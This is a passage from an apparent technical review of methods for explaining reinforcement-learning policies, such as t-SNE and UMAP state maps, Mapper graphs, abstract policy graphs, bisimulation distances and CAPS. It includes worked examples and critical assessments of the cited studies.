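Baram and colleagues used four criteria to choose among the candidate models.

| Criterion | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Difference between the model's values and the network's estimates | Low |
| Inertia | Spread of the states within each cluster | Low |
| Intensity factor | How often the agent stays in a cluster rather than leaving it | High |
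| Entropy | How hard it is to predict the next cluster | Low |

They ranked the models on each of the four criteria and looked for one that came first in every ranking. If there was none, they looked for one in the top two of every ranking, then the top three, and so on. They also built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none of these scored better than the chosen model on any criterion. Random clusters are easy to beat, though, because they mix states from all parts of the game, whereas k-means minimises inertia by design and the time window tends to produce clusters in which the agent stays for a while. Comparing the chosen model with clusters of raw screens, or of an untrained network's activity, would better test whether the DQN's representation matters.

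The value error needs a value for each abstract state. By the Bellman equation, this is the reward from the next skill plus the discounted value of the abstract state it leads to. If v is the list of values, r the list of rewards, P the table of transition probabilities, k the length of a skill and I the identity matrix, then

v = r + γᵏPv, and therefore v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

All three papers on the method print a plus sign where there should be a minus in the formula for state values. Suppose abstract state A leads to B with no reward and a discount of 0.9, and B earns 10 and ends the run. The correct values are 9 for A and 10 for B. With the plus sign, A's value would be −9, as if a future reward were a loss. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the researchers report that the model's values were very similar to the network's estimates, which would be unlikely if they had used the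 printed formula.

That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimated value was one of the three numbers used for clustering, so each cluster contains states with similar estimates. The researchers also used the value error to select the model, which favours candidates that agree with the network. The agreement is not entirely circular, since the model's values come from rewards the agent earned. But the true values were unknown, so the researchers compared the model's values with the network's average estimate in each cluster. A disagreement would not have shown whether the model or the network was wrong. The recorded runs include the rewards, so one could instead compare the model's values with the average actual return from the states in each cluster.

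A different test avoids the network's estimates as a standard. Zahavy and colleagues built a model from 100 runs and inferred separate transition probabilities for the best and worst of them. They then followed 60 new runs and stopped a run as soon as its moves between clusters looked more like those of the worst runs. Baram and colleagues give the average scores:

| Game | All runs | Runs not stopped | Difference |
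|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The agent's path through the graph gives some indication of how well a run will go, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. The performance gain that Baram and colleagues report comes from removing unpromising runs from the average, and the agent did not play any better. Their idea was that a human could take over when a run looked unpromising, but they did not test what would happen if one did. A simpler warning sign, such as a low score so far, might have worked just as well.

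### Different screens with similar values

The DQN maps place two states together if the network represents them alike. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data*, instead place states together if similar things happen next. They define the distance between states x and z as

dist(x, z) = √∫ (p(y|x) − p(y|z))² dy

where p(y|x) is the probability density of moving from x to y. This resembles the "same future behaviour" sense of "alike", except that it ignores rewards. The probabilities are unknown for a real game, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from pairs of consecutive states, on the assumption that a small number of underlying factors governs the transitions. The result is a short list of coordinates for each state, called an embedding, in which the distance between two states approximates the formula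 above.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Demon Attack, an Atari game in which the player moves a cannon sideways and shoots at demons overhead. A trained DQN played 130 games, which gave 47,936 states, each recorded as the activities of 512 hidden units. They reduced each state to three coordinates and drew two t-SNE maps, one from the original activities and one from the three coordinates, both coloured by the DQN's estimated value. Neighbouring states tended to have similar values on both maps. The second map had clearer clusters and fewer outliers every time they repeated the experiment.

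They then examined three pairs of states that were far apart in the original data but close together after the embedding. In one pair, a laser was about to destroy a demon in both screens. In another, two new demons were appearing above the cannon while a third enemy was already closer. In the last pair, the cannons were waiting for targets and moving towards the centre from opposite sides. The screens in each pair looked different but had similar estimated values.

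The original data here were the DQN's hidden-unit activities, so the network gave similar values to states that it represented quite differently. Someone looking only at the first map would have missed the similarity. The three pairs show that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers picked them as illustrations from the more than a billion pairs that 47,936 states form.

### How researchers use the maps now

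Later researchers have mostly used these maps to compare policies. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to collect cubes and made t-SNE maps of its camera images, tinted by the action it chose. Images with the same tint mostly formed groups under a good policy but were scattered across the map under a barely trained one. The map for a faulty policy that never turned left had no patches of green, the colour for "left", although counting the actions would have revealed that too.

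In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. They joined each state and its reward into one list, applied t-SNE, and coloured the dots by reward. Using 50 games, they compared their training method with a variant of it and with a standard method called MAPPO. The map for MAPPO covered a larger area, and they concluded that MAPPO explored more meaningless states. The map for their own method had more warm-coloured dots, which they took as a sign that the method found valuable actions at key moments.

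The size of a t-SNE map is poor evidence of how widely an agent explores because, as van der Maaten and Hinton note, the similarities between distant dots hardly change when the whole map grows or shrinks. The colours show only the reward for a single step, so a state that leads to a large reward ten steps later would look worthless. The reward also helped determine the dots' positions, so some grouping by colour was inevitable, as in the Semi Aggregated MDP.

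Few researchers have studied such maps as explanations. In the literature up to 2024, Saulières found ten papers that explain a policy through visual analysis, fewer than for any other way of explaining policies. Three of the ten concern the internal representations of a DQN, including the two 2016 papers by Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor. In all the studies described here, the researchers interpreted their own maps and did not test whether other people could interpret them.

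## How far projected maps can be trusted, and a topological alternative

Mathematicians have proved that if the original data form compact, well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. But someone looking at a t-SNE map has to reason in the other direction, and will probably take each clump of dots for a group of similar states and each gap for a real difference. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that this inference is unsafe, because data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce the same map.

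### Different data, the same map

Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The dataset's score is the average over all points. Tight clusters that are far apart score close to 1, and clusters with no separation score about 0.

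Their theorem applies to any dataset divided into at least two clusters of at least two points each, provided the score is defined. For any ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose score is ε times the first one's, but t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both at any perplexity. A "possible final map" is an arrangement in which the forces on every dot balance.

The proof relies on the formula for p(j|i), the probability of drawing state j as a neighbour of state i. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose four states form two pairs, A with B and C with D, and we add 100 to every squared distance:

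| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between pairs | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| p(B given A), with σ = 1 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

In the second dataset the four states are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws the same two pairs. The order of the distances is unchanged, so A's nearest neighbour is still B. The gaps on the map can therefore show correctly which states are closer without showing how much closer they are.

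The theorem requires the second dataset to have one dimension fewer than it has points, so a dataset that produced exactly the same map as the 120,000 Atari states would need 119,999 numbers per state. The researchers gave t-SNE only 50 per state, so the theorem does not prove that their maps exaggerate anything. When Bergam and colleagues applied PCA before t-SNE, on 1,000 points in two clusters, the maps no longer matched exactly, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

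When all points are almost equally far apart, which is common in data with many dimensions, tiny changes in the distances can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues drew several unrelated-looking maps from sets of 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1%. In another experiment, t-SNE showed two clear clusters in 400 points with 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters vanished from the map because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

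t-SNE can also hide outliers, which is a problem for anyone looking for unusual states. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large dataset, t-SNE can separate one dot from the others by at most about 3.3 times the width of the others, however extreme the original point is. In practice, the separation was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart. A policy's rare failure could likewise end up at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

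UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a newer method that also arranges points by their neighbours, has similar weaknesses. It lacks the exact invariance, but in the same experiments it drew a weakly clustered dataset much like a strongly clustered one and tended to place outliers inside clusters.

### Stable pictures of noise

Both methods use random numbers, so two runs on the same data can give different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured this variation by repeatedly running UMAP, with its default settings, on 31 datasets. They made 1,000 maps each for most datasets with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 each for those with up to two million, and 10 each for larger ones. They then shifted, rotated and resized each map to fit the first one as closely as possible, and measured the remaining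 difference.

Some datasets gave almost the same map on every run, while the maps of others varied a great deal. For 200 points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters differed between runs, so two analysts using identical settings could have reported different numbers of groups.

Stability across runs is also weak evidence that a map's patterns are real. A Gaussian cloud has no clusters and thins out smoothly from a dense middle, but UMAP drew it with dense and sparse patches that hardly moved over 1,000 runs. This is probably because every run used the same sample of points, with the same accidental clumps, and only the projection's random choices changed.

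Nylund and colleagues therefore disturbed the data before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and took each point's median position over all runs. Noise of 1% or 5% weakened the false patches without much effect on the usual measures of map quality. Larger amounts damaged the fine detail. A more direct test for a policy is to let the agent play new games and map those states instead.

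### How scientists read the maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examines 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 46, the researchers interpreted several clusters together, for example by comparing their positions. In 29, they related the projected map to another variable, often shown by colour, which is also how people read a map of state values.

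Cashman and colleagues found several recurring errors, although they did not count them. Researchers treated the distance between two clusters as a measure of their difference, even with methods that do not preserve such distances. They interpreted the axes or quadrants of maps whose axes have no meaning. Some looked for clusters with PCA, which is poorly suited to finding them, and some ran statistical tests on the projected positions as though these were the original measurements. Many papers also omitted settings such as the perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had tried several settings and kept the most convenient map.

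*Ptolemy* (2026), which presents a UMAP map of data analyses, suggests reading long distances more cautiously, so that distant dots are taken as unrelated but a dot twice as far away is not taken as twice as unrelated. However, it overstates the reliability of short distances. Bergam and colleagues cite a recent proof that any method limited to a small, fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

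### Checking clusters against the neighbour graph

Like t-SNE, UMAP first finds each point's neighbours and then places the points on the map. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) check the first stage separately. Their method treats the neighbours as a graph with weighted links and needs a label for every point, such as a known class.

Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label:

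precision = (weight of links to the same label) / (weight of all links)

Recall measures whether the points with a given label are connected to each other:

recall = linked / (linked + missing)

Here "linked" is the number of same-label points directly linked to the point in question. In the strict version, every other same-label point counts as missing. In the lenient version, a same-label point counts as missing only if no chain of links between same-label points connects it to the point in question.

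van der Hoorn and colleagues tried this on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small ones. At 5, precision and lenient recall were both 1. Strict recall reached 1 at 68. By 149 precision had fallen to 0.37, which means that most of the link weight joined points from different clusters.

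The same measures can show which stage caused a false gap. On a UMAP map of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, one class appeared in two parts with another class between them. The divided class had very high lenient recall, so its members were connected in the graph and the split must have arisen when UMAP placed the dots. A second run with the same settings drew the class in one piece.

One could label the Seaquest states "diver on board" and test whether the network really represents them separately. The method can't confirm a cluster that nobody has a label for, which is often the kind a viewer hopes to discover.

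### Colour and position on a value map

On a map of state values, a dot's colour is more reliable than its position. The network estimates each state's value before the projection starts, so a misplaced dot still has the right colour for its estimate. But a bad projection can put states with different values side by side, or scatter similar states so that readers miss what they have in common.

A reader with access to the data can run two checks. One is to repeat the projection with different random numbers, then with a little noise or a fresh set of runs, and to rely only on clusters that keep coming back. The other is to compare the values of neighbours on the map with those of neighbours in the original data. For state i, the average difference from its k nearest neighbours is

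d(i) = (1/k) Σ |V(i) − V(j)|, summed over the k neighbours j

Suppose a state has an estimated value of 8. Its three nearest neighbours in the original data have values of 7.8, 8.1 and 8.3, which gives an average difference of d = 0.2. Its three nearest neighbours on the map have values of 8.1, 3.0 and 2.5, which gives d = 3.5. The map has placed the state among states with quite different estimated values. If this happens to many states in a region, the viewer shouldn't interpret the pattern of colours there.

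A low d on the map is not enough to show that neighbouring states are alike, because very different states can have equal values. It is therefore also worth counting how many of the map neighbours are neighbours in the original data. For an Atari map, this count should use the 512 activations, because using the 50 numbers left after PCA would miss any distortion that PCA introduced. Neither d nor the neighbour count shows whether the estimated values are accurate.

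### The Mapper algorithm

In *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced Mapper, an algorithm that turns a dataset into a small graph instead of flattening it. Mapper is topological, meaning that it is designed to preserve how the data connect, including branches and loops, but not long distances.

The user first chooses a filter, a function that assigns a number to every point. For a policy, the obvious filter is the state value. Mapper covers the filter's range with overlapping intervals of equal length and separately clusters the points whose values fall in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their clusters share a point.

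Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a left or a right route. There are eight states, with these invented values:

- start: 2.0
- left route: L1 = 4.6, L2 = 6.1, L3 = 7.6
- right route: R1 = 4.4, R2 = 5.9, R3 = 7.4
- end, the last state before the goal: 10.0

We use three intervals of length 4 that overlap by 1. Within each interval, we put two states in the same cluster if moves connect them directly or through other states in that interval.

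| Interval | States | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | start, L1, R1 | {start, L1, R1} |
| 4 to 8 | L1, L2, L3, R1, R2, R3 | {L1, L2, L3} and {R1, R2, R3} |
| 7 to 11 | L3, R3, end | {L3, R3, end} |

The bottom cluster shares L1 with the left cluster and R1 with the right one. The top cluster shares L3 with the left cluster and R3 with the right one. The graph therefore has four nodes in a loop, with one branch for each route. States L2 and R2 have almost the same value but belong to different nodes, because no chain of moves within their interval connects them.

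This result depends on all three choices. With a single interval from 1 to 11, the eight states form one node and the routes disappear. Without overlap, no two clusters share a state, so the graph has no links. If we cluster by value alone, the six states in the middle interval become one node, and the two routes look like one.

The right choices are less obvious on real data. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), which presents a tool that uses Mapper to compare explanations of machine-learning models, describes the typical failures. Many intervals or little overlap can give a large, loosely connected graph, and too much overlap links too many nodes. In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) found that very narrow intervals can create false loops even in data with a simple shape. They compared several versions of Mapper on stability, cluster quality and preservation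 of shape, and none was best on all three.

Clustering methods are also unstable, which in general makes the whole graph unstable, according to *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (2020). *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) lists the choice of distance measure as another cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own clustering rule tends to find only the dense clusters when densities differ widely. They recommend drawing the graph at several resolutions, since a feature that persists is less likely to be an artefact.

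### Mapper applied to state values

Nakamura and Shibuya adapted Mapper to reinforcement learning and removed two of these choices. Their version, RL Mapper, divides the range of state values into equal, non-overlapping intervals. It puts states from the same interval into one cluster if the agent's recorded moves connect them, and it links two clusters if the agent can move from a state in one to a state in the other. The user sets only the number of intervals. Each cluster is drawn as a node whose colour shows its average state value and whose size reflects how many states it contains.

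In the two-route example, dividing the range from 1 to 11 into three equal intervals would put the boundaries at about 4.3 and 7.7. The clusters would be {start}, {L1, L2, L3}, {R1, R2, R3} and {end}, and recorded moves would link them into the same loop as before. If the agent had never tried the right-hand route, that branch would be missing.

Nakamura and Shibuya first tested the method on a grid of 441 cells with walls, where they could compare the graph with a heat map. The agent could end a run by reaching a reward of 30, 50 or 1,000, and some cells carried a penalty of 500. After 10,000 practice runs, RL Mapper with ten intervals reduced the grid to 19 nodes. The graph shows two routes to the largest reward that split at a node with an average value of 337. On one route, the average rises to 444 at the next node and keeps rising to 954, while on the other it first drops to 270. Nakamura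 and Shibuya conclude that the agent takes the first route, and the heat map supports this.

They then reduced the largest reward to 100 and the penalties to 40. The agent now settled for the reward of 30 because, as the graph shows, the path to the larger rewards begins with a drop in average value from 15.4 to 10.4. Yet the warmest node, nine cells near the reward of 100, has an average value of 96. A warm node shows how much reward the agent would collect from there, but the agent may never reach it from the start.

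Two other features of these graphs could mislead a viewer. The cell with the reward of 1,000 has a value of only 1 and appears in the coldest interval, because the run ends there and no further reward follows. The graphs also leave out rewards and penalties collected between nodes, so a move to a warmer node may incur a penalty that makes it a bad choice.

The second test was Taxi, which has too many state variables for a single heat map. With six intervals, RL Mapper produced a graph with 88 nodes after 5,000 practice runs and 46 after 10,000. Nakamura and Shibuya attribute the simplification to the values becoming smoother as the agent learned. The 46-node graph, built only from the values and recorded moves, contains all 404 reachable states and reproduces the four separate pieces of the Taxi network. In each piece, three routes join once the passenger is on board.

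That is good evidence that the method works on small problems whose structure is already known. Nakamura and Shibuya reported results for only one number of intervals per problem, so they did not show how much the graphs depend on that number. In the first grid, each interval spans about 100 points of value, so connected cells whose values differ by nearly that much can share a node. Nakamura and Shibuya also did not test whether other people could read the graphs.

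The clustering rule would also work less well on larger problems, because it needs the agent to return to exactly the same states. The agent does this constantly in Taxi, but a network playing an Atari game seldom produces the same 512 activations twice. The recorded moves would therefore form long, separate chains, roughly one per game, with few links between them. To join the chains, a designer would have to treat nearly identical states as the same, which again requires choosing a measure of similarity.

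## Merging states into a readable graph of the policy

Merging similar states lets runs share a graph even if they never pass through exactly the same state. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds an Abstract Policy Graph by merging states in which the policy takes the same action and the state values are similar. Each node is an abstract state with one action, and each link shows how likely that action is to lead to the next node. Because each link stands for a single move, rather than a whole sequence of moves as in the Semi Aggregated MDP, a viewer can follow the agent step by step.

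### How the algorithm builds the graph

The algorithm needs a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the policy's state values, and a sample of transitions. Each transition records a state, the action taken and the next state, and the sample can come from training. The algorithm describes states by binary features, such as whether the agent is holding a key. A designer has to convert other variables first, for example by replacing a car's speed with "faster than 50 km/h: yes or no". The algorithm then works as follows:

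1. Discard every transition whose action differs from the one the current policy would take, and sort the rest into one group per action.
2. Calculate how important each feature is for the state value within each group.
3. Find the group that contains the most important feature, and split it into states with that feature and states without it.
4. Recalculate the importances in the two new groups and return to step 3, until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
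5. Turn each group into a node. The probability on a link is the share of the first node's transitions that end in the second. Transitions that finish a run lead to a special end node.

The importance of a binary feature f in a group is

I(f) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. The algorithm ignores the sign when it compares features. The square root is ½ when both settings of the feature are equally common, and it shrinks as one of them becomes rare.

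Topin and Veloso give an example in which an agent manufactures items. Its goal is to obtain item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and the agent can hold only one of each item. The agent loses 1 point on every step except the last, and nothing is random. The agent doesn't need the remaining item, item 2.

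| Items held | Action | State value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make 4 | −3 |
| 4 | Make 3 | −2 |
| 3 | Make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |

The "make 4" group contains states worth −3 and states worth −1. If both are equally common in the sample, the importance of holding item 3 is (−3 + 1) × ½ = −1. With a threshold below 1, the algorithm splits the group, and the graph is a chain: make 4, make 3, make 4, make 1, end. With a threshold of 1 or more, the group stays whole. The graph then shows "make 4" leading to "make 3" half the time and to "make 1" the other half, which looks random but depends only on whether the agent holds item 3.

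Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 for problems of this kind. They recommend setting the threshold, ε, to the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state. They reason that changing one feature within a finished node should then change the value by at most ε on average, but this overlooks the square root in the formula. At an importance of 1, the average values with and without the feature differ by 2 if half of the states have it, and by 10 if 1% do.

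The running time is O(|F|² · N) for |F| features and N transitions. Once the algorithm splits a group on a feature, that feature has the same value throughout each half and can't cause another split there. Each transition therefore goes through at most |F| rounds of splitting, and each round examines |F| features. In the worst case, every feature doubles the number of nodes, so the graph can be large even when the algorithm runs quickly.

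The splits also describe each node exactly. In an eight-item problem, one node contained all the states in which the agent held items 2 and 3, and the action for that node was to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 were the ingredients of item 1, so a supervisor could check the node against the recipe.

### Tests on manufacturing problems

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on randomly generated manufacturing problems, with 100 problems for each setting. In some problems, using an ingredient did not always consume it. Problems with 15 items have 32,768 states. They checked whether the node descriptions correctly identified which features mattered in a given state. More than 93% of these classifications were correct when the sample covered 10% of the states in which a run could continue, and 98.7% were correct when it covered 80%.

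Topin and Veloso also used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. In problems without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct, so harmful merges like the one in the four-item example must have been rare. In problems with randomness, accuracy fell steadily the further ahead they predicted. They think this is because each link's probability is an average over all the states in a node, while the agent is in one particular state.

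In the last test, the number of states doubled with each added item, from 32 to more than a billion, while the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. The problems took about two actions per item to solve, so a problem with a billion states took only about 60 steps. The researchers suggest that the size of the graph depends mainly on the length of the solution.

These results show that merging can greatly shrink a huge state network, but the test problems suited the method. All features were binary. Nearly every step carried the same penalty, so a state's value directly measured how many steps remained. The values were also exact, because they were calculated rather than estimated by a trained network.

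### When similar values are misleading

Ideally, Topin and Veloso would merge two states only if the agent's action probabilities were about the same from both at every future step. Checking this takes a lot of computation, so they use the state value, which is usually available already. They argue that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, and that the agent therefore probably treats them alike. Three examples with invented numbers test this premise. In each, the policy takes the same action in every state, and the threshold is 1.

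Suppose half of the states in a group lack a feature and are worth 9, and the other half have it and are worth 3. The feature's importance is (9 − 3) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3, so the algorithm correctly splits the group. But if only one state in a hundred had the feature, its importance would be 6 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.6, and the group would stay whole. The algorithm can therefore leave a rare bad state in a node of mostly good ones, where readers of the graph won't see it.

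The second illustration compares a sure reward with a gamble. An agent opens a box and collects the contents on its next move. One kind of box always contains 5 points, and the other is equally likely to contain 10 points or nothing. Without discounting, both states have a value of 5, so the importance of the kind of box is zero and the algorithm merges them. If both kinds are equally common, the merged node's links lead to 5 points half the time and to 10 points or nothing a quarter of the time each, which is wrong for either kind of box.

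Illustration 3 shows two features that matter only in combination. An agent tries a key in a lock, and each can be red or blue. The state's value is 10 if the colors match and 0 if they don't, and all four color combinations are equally common. The average value is therefore 5 for either key color and for either lock color. Each feature alone has an importance of zero, so the node is not split, and its average value of 5 matches none of its states' actual values.

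Only the gamble contradicts the premise that states of similar value are alike. In the key-and-lock case, the values differ by 10, but the algorithm misses this because it examines one feature at a time. A designer could catch such cases by also checking the spread of values within each node. If the algorithm split the group by key colour anyway, the lock colour would have an importance of 5 in each half, and the next split would separate the matches from the mismatches.

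The corridor with the pit shows how much a graph can leave out even when the algorithm works as intended. The policy goes right in all four upper cells, whose values run from 7.29 to 10. The recommended threshold is the smallest gap between the two Q-values in any cell, which is 1.54. No binary feature can have an importance greater than the standard deviation of the values, which is 1.01. This is below the threshold, so the four cells become a single "go right" node, and the graph doesn't show that stepping left is fatal in one of them.

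A stricter rule would prevent this merge. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups states only if their Q-values under the best policy are nearly identical for every action. This would separate the cell beside the pit from its neighbour, because their Q-values for going left are far apart. It would still merge the two boxes if their other actions also had equal Q-values.

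### Bisimulation as a stricter standard

The "same future behaviour" sense of "alike" is based on bisimulation, which compares where the agent goes as well as how much reward it can expect. Its original form requires the rewards and transition probabilities to match for every action, not only those the policy chooses. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004) that this is too strict in practice. If two states lead to a slightly rewarding state with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, they are not bisimilar, although merging them would do little harm. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly.

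Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a display of one policy, the relevant version is the one that Castro tied to the agent's own actions. With weights added, it is

d(s,t) = c_R · |r(s) − r(t)| + c_T · W(s,t)

Here r(s) is the expected reward at the next step, and c_R and c_T are weights. W measures how much the probabilities of the next states from s differ from those from t. If we picture each set of probabilities as piles of sand, with one pile per state, W is the least work needed to rearrange the piles for s to match the piles for t. The work for each move is the amount of sand moved times the distance d between the two states. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances settle.

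For the two boxes, we can set both weights to 1. Opening either box earns nothing immediately. The state "holding 5 points" is at distance 5 from both "holding 10" and "holding nothing", so

d = 0 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5

The boxes have equal value but are not bisimilar, because the contents are part of the next state. If the agent instead received the points on opening the box and the run then ended, the formula would compare only the expected rewards, which are both 5, and the distance would be zero.

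The distance still limits how much the values can differ, but the limit now depends on the weights. If c_T is at least as large as the discount factor γ and the weights add up to no more than 1, then

c_R · |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s,t)

Ferns and colleagues proved this for values under the best policy, using the original distance, which takes the largest difference over all actions. They suggest c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.05 then guarantees that the values differ by at most 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original distance gives no such guarantee for other policies, and a trained agent's policy is usually not the best one. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) proves the bound for the version tied to the agent's own policy, with a reward weight like the one above.

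Bisimulation distances take a lot of computation because a program has to repeatedly solve a sand-moving problem for every pair of states and each action. Castro, Kastner and colleagues estimate that each round in practice takes roughly the number of actions times the fifth power of the number of states, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for 500 states and six actions. The program also needs the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown. If nothing is random, each state has only one successor, so there is no sand to divide, but a million states still form about 500 billion pairs.

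The MICo distance takes less computation because it averages the distances between next states drawn independently from each side, instead of searching for the best plan. This reduces the total computation to roughly the fourth power of the number of states. MICo still bounds the difference in values, and a program can learn it from recorded transitions. However, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself, which is a drawback for merging. Two independent openings of the gamble box give different contents half the time, so its distance from itself is ½ × 10 = 5, the same as its distance from the safe box.

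Even when bisimulation is feasible to compute, the resulting graph may be too large to read. In *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) counted how many groups of states different methods needed to keep about 99% of the best achievable return. Their method looks for "tangle cores", densely connected regions of the state network separated by bottlenecks.

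| Problem | States | Bisimulation groups | Tangle cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 104 | 87 | 4 |
| Nine rooms | 196 | 157 | 9 |
| Taxi | 500 | 121 | 11 |
| Chain without bottlenecks | 100 | 8 | 94 |

Bisimulation merges few states in the room problems because similar-looking cells are at different distances from the goal and so have different values. It does well on the chain, whose rewards are symmetrical. Tangle cores may overlap, so a doorway can belong to both of the rooms it connects. A graph with one node per room would be a readable floor plan but would show expected reward poorly, since cells at opposite ends of a room can have quite different values and call for different actions.

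### CAPS: a graph with verbal labels

*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds a short verbal description to each node of the graph so that viewers can tell what it means. The user first writes simple statements about the task, such as "the car is moving left slowly", and tests for when each one is true. The program then records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.

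CAPS groups these steps with a clustering method called CLTree, which scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree's branches end in regions where real points are dense, and these regions become the clusters. CAPS includes the estimated value and the chosen action in the data, so both influence the grouping. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, broader nodes. CAPS chooses the height that minimizes the sum of three quantities: the error in the clusters' values, the unpredictability of the action within a cluster, and a penalty for each additional node. The printed formula for the value error leaves out the rewards earned between clusters, so even a perfect grouping would have some error wherever rewards are not zero.

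CAPS includes a statement in a node's label if it is true in a large enough share of the node's states. An earlier method required a statement to be true in all of them and sometimes produced no description at all. CAPS joins two statements with "and" if they are strongly correlated, and with "or" if they are not or if they exclude each other. This rule can produce misleading labels. For example, if two unrelated statements are each true in 95% of the states, both are true in about 90% of them, but CAPS would join them with "or" because their correlation is near zero.

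CAPS also outlines some nodes in red as critical. For policies that choose actions probabilistically, these are always the tenth of the nodes where the choice is most predictable on average. A red outline therefore shows how a node ranks within one graph and does not mean that a mistake there would greatly reduce the reward.

The main example is Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first rock back and forth to gain speed. In the graph, the car alternates between its actions at the bottom of the valley. High on the left slope, in a node marked critical, it usually stops accelerating, and its momentum carries it down and up the other side.

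### What the user study found

Few researchers test such displays on people. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same title as Saulières's, found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. McCalmone and colleagues recruited 120 online workers without requiring any knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw a picture of the car at one moment, with either one of three graphs or no graph. Those with a graph first had to find the node that matched the picture. They then learned which node was correct and had to predict the car's next action.

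| Display | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | | 3% | |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The 80% success rate for CAPS in the paper's abstract covers only the 20 slowest responses. The rate across all responses was 70%. Participants without a graph did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions, probably because the sensible-looking answer, accelerating towards the goal, was wrong.

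CAPS had an advantage because its rivals' graphs had no verbal labels. Zahavy and colleagues' nodes showed images, and participants had almost no way to identify the nodes in Topin and Veloso's graph, although that method can describe its nodes by their features. Missing labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 28% of those participants predicted the right action even after learning the correct node. The graphs also differed in their groupings and layout, and the study can't separate these effects. It used three moments from one run of one simple task. None of the questions concerned expected reward, which CAPS uses to form the nodes but does not display in them.

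*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new summary of how several agents work together with abstract policy graphs placed side by side, one per agent. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the new summary, but showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings. The researchers think this may be because the graphs' flowchart-like layout felt familiar.

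### Letting the critic choose where to split

Abstract policy graphs need a short list of actions, but a robot's action may be a force of any strength. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions and imitates the policy in each region with a simple formula, which calculates the action as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Each region has a centre, and each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, so the regions form a Voronoi partition.

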